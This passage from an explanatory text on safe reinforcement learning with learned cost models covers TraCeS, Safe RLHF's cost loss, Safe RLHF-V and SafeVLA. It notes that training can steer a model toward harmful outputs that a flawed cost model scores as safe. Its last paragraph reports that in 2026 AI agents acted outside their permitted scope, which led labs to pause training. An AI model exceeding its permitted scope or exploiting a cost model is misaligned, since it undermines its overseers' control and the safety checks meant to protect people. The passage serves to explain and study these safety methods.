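The number of trajectories understates the labelling work, because each trajectory had a label every 20 steps, or up to 50 labels in Walker2d. Most labels came from the simulator, but in one small study a person watched 100 trajectories per training run and judged whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. TraCeS again produced fewer violations than the earlier method, although the person only had to spot falls, which are easy to see.

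The learned cost may differ from the true cost. A harmful step gets a low learned cost if it is also common in accepted trajectories, and a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a scratch from a death. Low and colleagues suggest labels graded by severity as future work.

### Language models and robots

No simulator can supply the true cost of a language model's output, so someone has to judge the text. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the response is complete, whether or not it is harmful. A half-finished sentence may turn out to be harmful or harmless, so a failure is usually a property of the whole response.

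Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. For the second, people compared pairs of responses and also marked each one as harmful or harmless. If response a is the more harmful of the two, the loss is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(sₐ C(a)) − log σ(s_b C(b))

where C is the learned cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the responses in order, and the other two place the boundary between harmless and harmful at 0. A Lagrangian method then trains the language model to be helpful while keeping the expected cost below a limit. After three rounds, each with new human judgments, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from about 53 percent to about 2.5 percent.

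Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 although one response in ten is harmful. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable margin that makes the limit stricter, but under any limit on the average, harmless responses can still offset harmful ones to some extent. Training can also lead the model towards harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, which is one reason to collect new judgments in every round.

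*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images as input, and reports improvements of about 34 percent in both safety and helpfulness. *SafeVLA* (2025) applies a constrained MDP to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The state includes those images, and failures are physical events such as harmful collisions. In simulated household tasks, it reduced the total cost of safety violations by about 84 percent compared with the best earlier method, with a slightly higher success rate. That figure covers only the kinds of harm that the researchers had assigned a cost.

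A language model that can use software tools may also do harm while reaching an acceptable final answer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning after their agents acted outside their permitted scope. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A pause can prevent further harm even if the training signal did not reflect the first incident, but only if someone notices the incident by other means.
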